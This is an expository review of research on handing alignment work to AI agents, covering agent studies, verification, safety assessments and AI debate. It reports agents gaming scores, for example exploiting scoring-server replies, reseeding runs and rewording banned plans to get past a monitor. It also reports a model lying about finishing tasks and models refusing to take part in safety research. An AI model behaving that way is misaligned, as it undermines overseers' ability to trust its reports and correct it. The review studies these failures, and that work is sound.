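Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others kept retrying with different random starting points until a run scored well by chance, or used the scoring server's replies to work out some of the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

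Even honest agents could submit as often as they liked and see their score each time, so they had practised on the test that gave the 0.97. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the agents found something real.

### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong training is a stand-in for a future problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on problems that existing models have, such as inventing claims and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is a newer version of the study of ten kinds of misbehaviour mentioned earlier.

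Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before testing a method, an agent had to explain it in a short paper, so it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for banned shortcuts such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model, and a separate program scored the model.

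For each of three to five tests, that program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. This is the same calculation as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The program then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. When Chen and colleagues let agents work with only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

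For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every failure they reduced bad behaviour in conversations that an AI auditor created to provoke it. This is broader evidence of transfer than Wen and colleagues had, although even the larger models were small by frontier companies' standards.

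The methods reduced general capability more than the study's summary suggests. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, according to an appendix by Chen and colleagues. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

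Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while each person earned $150 an hour.

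Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, a problem that a second attempt might fix. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points too high. The unseen test and the larger models help check for this, since a lucky score wouldn't carry over to them.

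The agents did about as well in thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea as in thirty where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems like these. But people had already guided the agents by choosing the failures, the tests and the rules.

Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. In a few, the agent tried to word a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

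#### Helping to align a more capable model

In most of these experiments a strong model improved much weaker ones, but developers would need the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by a common index (158 against 156). In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with only around 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

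That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The score came from the same kind of AI-run audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covered only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall.

### Results from October 2026

An AI assistant needs much less ability when people plan its search. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a method called recursive safety improvement. In each round, software attacks a model to find requests it wrongly obeys, tests combinations of known training methods on a small scale, and trains the model fully with the most promising ones. The safest result is the starting model for the next round, provided that it still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, proposed and refined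 the combinations.

Zheng and colleagues ran this on four models. The success rate of one kind of attack kept out of training fell from 86% to 31% on average. But the process stopped after one to three successful rounds on each model, because no new candidate passed the checks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is recursive only in a limited sense, since the target model changes from round to round while the helper and the search procedure stay the same.

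Agents with more freedom have matched professional work on general training. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents took 104 hours and about $12,000 to turn a raw four-billion-parameter model into an assistant that scored 67.3 on six tasks, compared with 66.5 for the version released by the model's developer. The agents mostly combined known methods, and their clearest limit was that they had few different ideas. Wen and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they weren't given starting directions. However, Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and the final score, so it is unclear how much this limit matters when the score is good.

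Agents are also getting better at choosing which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models plan experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote all the code. It compared them with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score, though the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* also used problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, unlike much alignment research.

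### Choosing what to measure

Agents still benefit a lot from human direction when they have to design the test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents. Each agent had to choose an ability to measure, write ten tasks and a way of grading them, and revise the benchmark over ten rounds. Other models attempted the tasks, and AI judges checked whether the benchmark was valid, because an agent can easily make a test hard by making it impossible.

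An agent working without human guidance produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100. A test that easy can't be used to distinguish between good models. When people gave a one-sentence description of a test of whether authors had answered a reviewer's criticism, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the resulting benchmark. When they wrote detailed instructions and supplied selected source material, it scored 65.9. Detailed instructions made less difference on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where the score fell from 90.7 to 84.4.

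The result without human help comes from a single run, in which the agent also chose its own subject, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The judges ran on the same model as the agent that built the benchmark, so they may have shared its blind spots. They did catch some bad mistakes, such as a draft with notes that gave away the answers. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve.

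Studies of *research taste*, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, find a similar weakness. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents often proposed the same broad directions as research that people later published, but seldom the same concrete approach. Proposals that differed from the human research tended to be weaker, so the agents weren't simply finding good ideas that people had missed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced safety researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every other model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and with so few pairs, even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The human standard is also shaky, because researchers agreed with each other only 53%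 of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement reached 77% only for pairs that someone had judged with strong confidence, after discussion, to be clearly different in quality.

Models barely beat chance at judging proposals in August but could beat experts at planning experiments in October. The difference may be partly because Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but the tasks also differ. In *TasteVal* a model gets a score after each experiment and can change its plan, so it can recover from a poor first choice. In *TASTE* it has to predict what people will think of a proposal that nobody has carried out. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need much taste if they can try enough ideas. Their results support this where trying an idea takes few resources and the score is reliable, but trying more ideas doesn't help in choosing the score.

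None of these studies tests the most conceptual work. Even the proposals in *TASTE* are for empirical research, which is easier to evaluate.

### How capable the helpers were, and how dangerous

| Result | Helper model | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: PGR of 0.97 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The problem, the score and vague starting directions |
| Chen and colleagues: ten failures reduced in small models | Claude Opus 4.8 | The failures, the tests and the rules |
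| Chen and colleagues: a more capable model partly aligned | Claude Sonnet 5 | The audit, the failures and the training method |
| Zheng and colleagues: one to three rounds of safety training | GPT-4o | Almost the whole search procedure |
| Jaffe and Sherburn: experiments planned better than by experts | Claude Opus 5.5 | The problem and the score |

These models were capable enough, but weaker ones might have been too. How capable a model must be also depends on how much of the work people have done in advance. GPT-4o could steer a search whose steps Zheng and colleagues had already written down, while Opus 4.6 had to devise the methods, write the code and work out why experiments failed.

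The models in the two main alignment studies were probably below the danger threshold, since METR's low estimate of catastrophic risk covers Opus 4.6 and very likely Opus 4.8. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* provides some evidence about the previous generation. It tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but early Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in the research, which limits their usefulness as research assistants.

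AI seems to have become useful for outcome-gradable alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Carlsmith expects the same for alignment research as a whole. He argues that AI able to take control from people would also be able to do top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. But if it only has to do this eventually, its hacking skill could still be well ahead of its judgement.

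Newer models may be much closer to the danger threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist was by then calling for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Agents were still bad at choosing what to measure around this time. If they take another generation or two to get good at it, they may no longer be safe to use without strong precautions.

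### Why designing measures becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main limit on alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 20 to design and check a measure and 80 to find a method that improves it. If agents cut the 80 hours to 4, the project takes 24 hours, and designing and checking the measure goes from a fifth of the work to more than four fifths. Even if the agents took no time, the project would only go five times faster. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with people spending more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

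The measures also have to be better than before. Nine agents that can submit answers without limit will probably stumble on an unexpected flaw in the scoring, as Wen and colleagues found, while a researcher who tries four methods over a week probably won't. To make their scores harder to game, Chen and colleagues needed several tests for each failure, another that the agents never saw, and checks on general capability. They read about 25 questions and 25 model answers themselves for each candidate test. They expect that people will have to choose new tests as models improve and the old ones become too easy.

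Some failures have no test, so agents have no score to improve. These failures may be new, or they may have been too rare and minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which failures will appear in the next generation, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each measurement takes days. In two days, one GPU can train 96 candidate models if each attempt takes 30 minutes, but only one if each attempt takes the full two days.

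AI may eventually help with this bottleneck too. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training partly because a general solution would let people train agents to judge work that has no objective score, even if human judgements of that work were unreliable. The methods would first have to work on large models and on tasks very different from choosing between chat replies. In the one production trial so far, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

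## Checking alignment research that AI systems produce

The plan to hand alignment research to AI relies on Leike's idea that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. If that is right, AI agents can do the research while people stay in control by judging the results. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike allows for exceptions, such as signing your name, which is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. But Leike claims that checking is easier in academic research, including alignment research.

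Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

In alignment research, checking is easiest for proofs that a computer can verify, code that comes with tests, and experiments that produce a score, such as those in which agents outdid human researchers. In each case, someone has already decided what counts as success. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the theorem has much to do with safety. Even the Instagram example has this limit, since a visitor can see that the site works but not whether it leaks passwords.

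People know most about what AI can do on tasks that are easy to score, because benchmarks contain a lot of them. Easy scoring also lets developers train models on similar tasks. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that benchmarks therefore overestimate how capable models are in general, but its evidence that models do worse on work that people grade by hand is only anecdotal.

### When the customer can't tell

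Wentworth, who criticised Carlsmith's picture of the sweet spot, thinks checking is usually hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the things in his house, such as his monitor, refrigerator and flip-flops. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research outsourced to AI to go wrong in the same way, though he doesn't rule out that it could work.

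A commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, and mostly found clever ideas when learning more about them. The comparison also leaves out how little most of these faults matter. A mediocre refrigerator still keeps food cold, and people benefit enormously from relying on work they haven't checked. An example in the discussion under the post is closer to research. Someone who reads a single biology paper can look for invented data or dubious statistics, but can't tell from the paper alone whether its main result is right.

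Wentworth's earlier post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), attributes the difficulty of outsourcing to the customer's ignorance. It opens with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help this client much. A client who doesn't know what to ask for may also fail to notice that the result is wrong, and so not know to correct it. Wentworth advises people who hope to outsource alignment to become better at it themselves, and he thinks even partial expertise would help.

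A critical review of the post replied that if checking were no easier than inventing, someone who solved alignment without AI help couldn't convince anyone. This is a good answer to the strongest version of Wentworth's view, because people do sometimes recognise good ideas they didn't come up with themselves.

AI adds a selection problem, however. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's 2022 post setting out the plan, objected that rewarding proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Suppose agents write 1,000 proposals, of which only 20 are sound, and a reviewer accepts all 20 along with 5% of the 980 flawed ones. The accepted proposals then include 49 flawed ones, more than twice the number of sound ones. If developers train the agents on the reviewer's decisions, the agents learn which flaws the reviewer misses.

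### Finding flaws and ruling them out

Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth uses this example to argue that people expect checking to be easier because they think of a biased sample of problems, such as equations and passwords, whose answers are easy to check.

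Commenters answered that a customer can reject a program if it isn't clear that it will stop, and ask for one that obviously will. A developer could likewise reject any safety argument it can't follow. One commenter added that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The reply was that nobody expects investigators to catch all fraud, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing a mistake carried the death penalty. The answer to this was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

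People can often confirm a flaw quickly once someone has pointed it out. One commenter in this argument had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick soon after hearing it explained. Debate relies on this ability, which could also make AI critics very useful. But another commenter asked how repeatedly finding and fixing problems could ever give people good reason to believe that none are left. They need something close to that assurance before releasing a dangerous model.

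### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith thinks checking is easier for *empirical alignment research*, which can use experiments and mathematics as ordinary science does. For example, when researchers found that training models on insecure code made them misaligned in other ways, others could repeat the experiment and test rival explanations. Alignment researchers also have much better access to a model than neuroscientists have to a brain.

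People can't use these checks on *conceptual alignment research* when they need to evaluate it. Carlsmith's examples include formal definitions of agency and the original proposal for AI debate. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. Replying to a reader, Carlsmith agreed that companies will want AI that is good at conceptual *thinking*, since ordinary science needs it. This is somewhat reassuring for empirical alignment research, but much less so for questions that no experiment can settle in time.

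He proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to make the conceptual part easier to check. Experiments can show which methods help people judge philosophical arguments, even though they can't settle most of those arguments. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in an argument, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce the results with the model's help. For forecasting, they could train a model on data up to a certain date and ask it what happened next.

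These experiments are about evaluating *outputs*. Carlsmith also wants people to evaluate the *process* that produces them, much as someone who can't follow a string theory textbook might still ask about its authors' reputations. With AI, that largely means studying how behaviour generalises. Researchers could train a model on level-one physics problems and test it on level-two problems. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level three, where they can no longer check the answers. This method doesn't work if the model is scheming, because it may behave well on the problems people can check and badly on the rest.

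Both kinds of evaluation may be needed at once. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder suspect with a detailed, consistent alibi. The police find it convincing partly because they doubt the suspect could invent so much detail without making a mistake. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have correct answers, which would make those tasks poor tests of scalable oversight methods.

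*Preparing for Automated Alignment* (2026) proposes a simpler test: giving safety researchers faulty AI output without warning and seeing whether they notice. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss complicated ones too. Its author thinks the test mostly doesn't work in its current form, which is unfortunate because even a rough estimate of how often experts miss such flaws would be more useful than most of the arguments on either side.

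### How a safety assessment can be confidently wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, ask how undetected mistakes would affect a programme of automated alignment research. Such a programme ends in an *overall safety assessment*, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming. It might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The assessment has to show low risk before developers deploy the model. It also has to be calibrated, meaning that if assessors give each of 100 models a 99% chance of not scheming, about 99 of them should not be scheming.

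Developers can train models on many fuzzy tasks. People can't say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but they judge it reliably, so their answers work as training data. Training is harder on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but it helps much less when they all make the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence for it.

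A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. The first is to judge what indirect evidence implies about a powerful model. Researchers can't safely give the model a real chance to do serious harm, so they test its honesty, examine its internals or experiment on weaker models. The second is to combine many such results into one probability, even though the results may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Capability researchers have an easier job, because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve.

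If developers train agents on human judgements of alignment research, the agents learn the flaws in those judgements, and reviewers with the same flaws then approve the results. Even tasks that seem well defined involve some judgement. An agent that attacks a model to provoke bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a borderline transcript, and someone who reads only the final report may never learn what it decided.

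None of this requires scheming. Deliberate underperformance by AI researchers would make matters worse, but the plan can fail without it.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

People make systematic mistakes in alignment research too, so the case against automation depends partly on whether AI makes them harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues think it will. Training for human approval removes errors that reviewers notice but leaves those they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Anyone who notices can rename the file, but the model may still recognise the test from clues in the text that no reviewer would check.

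Agents can also write papers much faster than people can review them, and reviewers under pressure miss more. Later, agents may design the measures that other agents try to improve, so a hidden flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relies on it. Some solutions for superintelligence may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI research than in human research, but no measurements comparing the two. They do cite serious mistakes by current models: models have written convincing but false proofs, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch.

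Leike adds that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment research is their own field. This reasonably answers the worry about incomprehensible arguments, at least for a while, but it does less to address the flaws in judgement that reviewers share.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

People can also combine correct papers in the wrong way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Their example doesn't include figures, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

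Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming. Each paper describes one test, which a model passes with probability 0.8 if it isn't scheming and 0.4 if it is. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, each pass halves the odds of scheming, and the odds after ten passes are

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

The probability of scheming is then about 0.1%.

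Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption, such as that a schemer would reveal something in its written reasoning, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes each test with probability 0.8, just like any other model. The odds become

$$0.8 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{10} + 0.2 \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.201$$

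and the probability of scheming is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. An assessor who overlooks the shared assumption will report one chance in a thousand when it should be about one in six.

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

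After ten passes, more tests of the same kind are almost useless, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption. If five of the ten tests relied on a different, unrelated assumption, also with a 20% chance of being false, the probability would fall to about 5%. Research on the original assumption could help even more. If it cut the chance that the assumption is false to 2%, the probability after the same ten tests would be about 2%.

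Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. Replication would catch flukes and some coding mistakes. But if the replications all share a false assumption, running a hundred of them is no better than running the hundred tests in the table.

In practice, assessors have to work out for themselves which assumptions to worry about. Some are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same interpretability technique. Others are harder to find because they come from agents' shared weights and training data or from human reviewers' shared biases. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. An assessor might simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's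 choice. Bowkis and colleagues see some promise in Bayesian belief networks, a safety engineering tool that maps how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but an assessor can only include the dependences they know about.

### Why trial and error can't catch the worst mistake

Science can progress despite a lot of bad judgement because researchers tend to discover mistakes later. For example, Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the aether. Mistakes are harder to correct in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test with confidence. In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only when a misaligned model is already in use. If the model is dangerous enough, they won't get a chance to revise the assessment.

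Carlsmith contrasts this with capability research, where an undetected error might waste a training run but the developer can fix it and try again.

Trial and error can also work in alignment while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, because a developer can release a model, see what goes wrong and improve the alignment methods. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can test these methods reliably on weaker models. Their argument applies most clearly to the first model that could cause a catastrophe, because some mistakes may have had no visible effect until then.

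### Two ways to train better judgement

If agents have to get hard-to-supervise tasks right the first time, developers need a way to train them that doesn't depend on unaided human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues consider two possibilities, generalisation from easier tasks and scalable oversight.

*Generalisation* means training an agent on a task that people can score and relying on the skill to carry over to one they can't. Suppose developers want an agent that designs experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and it might learn what makes models honest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict their results. Developers can't directly check whether the skill has carried over, because they have no reliable way to score the experiments the agent designs.

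Some people hope that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement generally, since models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it without relying on much generalisation. They would trust generalisation more if researchers understood it well enough to predict when it works, or could score the original task.

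*Scalable oversight* tries to provide that score, often by splitting a hard question into easier ones. For instance, people assessing a new model might first judge the relevance of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Experts could easily disagree about that too. The method is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

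Putting the parts back together is also hard. Debate, for example, breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment consists of probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. In the illustration above, people could judge all ten papers correctly and still arrive at 0.1% by treating them as independent. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing scalable oversight method handles this satisfactorily.

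Researchers can study both remedies on problems with known answers. They could give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, or ask agents to continue a research project that people finished after the agents' training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, especially informative studies. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, and its success would show how much of the original information the studies preserve. Human reviewers would have less to read, although the two agents might overlook the same problems.

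Leike doubts that automation has to wait until these problems are solved. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by performance gap recovered or by having AI auditors look for misbehaviour. In others, they could write a scoring guide and revise it whenever agents find a way to cheat. Leike also points out that decisions based on research taste take up only a small part of researchers' time.

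One commenter on Leike's post thought that the performance gap recovered is easy to compute but misses the hard part of the problem. Another argued that fuzzy judgements occur throughout the research process, so nobody can separate them out and double-check them all. The time spent on a decision is also a poor guide to its importance. A researcher might take ten minutes to decide that a result applies to stronger models, and if that is wrong, a month of careful experiments won't make the conclusion correct.

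### Whether people must first know what alignment looks like

Some critics see a regress in automated evaluation. To build an AI that can tell whether other models are aligned, people seem to need to know already what an aligned model looks like. If they know that, they have solved much of the problem without the AI. Otherwise, they can't tell whether its verdicts are right, and any other AI they used to check those verdicts would need checking too.

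The objection matters most when an AI has to decide what counts as misalignment. If people supply a clear rule, they can have an AI test whether models break it and check a sample of the results against the rule. They have no such standard for checking a rule that the AI chooses.

Carlsmith denies that the plan is circular. He argues that people may not need to do much conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do it, just as they don't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build such an AI mainly by doing more of the empirical research they already do. He accepts that combining the evidence into a risk assessment takes some conceptual work, but hopes that people can do that work without much help from AI.

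The comparison with physics shows that the plan isn't circular in principle. It gives less reason to think the plan would work, because conceptual alignment research has no equivalent of the experiments that can expose an AI that is bad at physics.

Leike replies that the first goal is only to build a human-level alignment researcher. People don't have to recognise an aligned superintelligence at the start, as long as they can trust this model to do the research better than they would. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, Leike argues, so could the model. The regress is then much less severe, but people still have to judge whether to trust that first model.

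Another reply is that people often rely on work they can't verify. Scientists use results they have no time to replicate, partly because others can examine the methods and hold the researchers responsible for mistakes. Perhaps people could trust an AI evaluator in a similar way if it handled unclear cases predictably and let them correct it. But they could only correct the mistakes they noticed, and a predictable evaluator could make the same unnoticed mistake every time.

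## Debate: what the debaters and the judge must be able to do

Debate rewards a second AI for finding flaws in the first one's answer, and it relies on people being able to confirm a flaw once it has been pointed out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each model to expose the other's mistakes.

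### From a long program to one checkable fact

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model has written a change to a program that is too large for the human judge to review in full. A critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The critic picks one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first model assumes. The first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

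The judge doesn't read the program. A full review would cover every possible objection and reply, but a debate follows only one line of them, chosen by two models that are each trained to win. If the critic is good and its best objection fails, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the program. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate professionals' moves but can count the score at the end.

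A debater loses if the opponent refutes one of their points, even if the others stand. A short debate couldn't represent a long argument without this rule, but Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find it unnatural. A judge may still be swayed by an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and their test was small. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to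 it, and 74.4% of the time when the liar only had to get the judge to name any wrong digit.

### What a weak judge can decide in theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists use this as a rough standard of feasibility. The class *P* contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. *NP* contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a "yes" answer when given a suitable proof, as a completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution. *PSPACE* contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes P and NP and, most theorists believe, much harder problems, such as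 working out who wins a long board game under perfect play.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. Alone, H can decide problems in P. If a single model supplies proofs for H to check, it can decide problems in NP. If two models argue before it for a polynomial number of turns and both play perfectly, it can decide any problem in PSPACE. Call the models Alice and Bob. Alice wins on question q if

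$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H rules for her.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The rules make her say how many are in each half. If she correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to give 11 for the rest, where there are 10. Bob picks the second half, and Alice has to split that too. After about seven rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 99 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 99 by 3. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still only have to do some addition and check one number at the end.

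Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because the results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never errs. They think that once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are that good. People tend to accept an argument when they already like its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. A human judge also has to understand the last step of the debate. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters may narrow the dispute to one simple inference that uses terms the judge doesn't know.

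### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, a December 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers again, this time using the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the product isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but doesn't know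 which. A guess will be wrong nine times out of ten, and even a correct guess only leads to another ten ranges.

This problem doesn't arise in the original theory, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factor. Making both models more capable doesn't necessarily help, since the dishonest one can choose a larger number. The critic must be able to find the flaws its particular opponent can create, which is a stricter requirement than being good at finding flaws in general.

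### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which an honest model arguing for the right answer needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the solution is. A person could then give training feedback on an entire legal contract after seeing only a few sentences of it.

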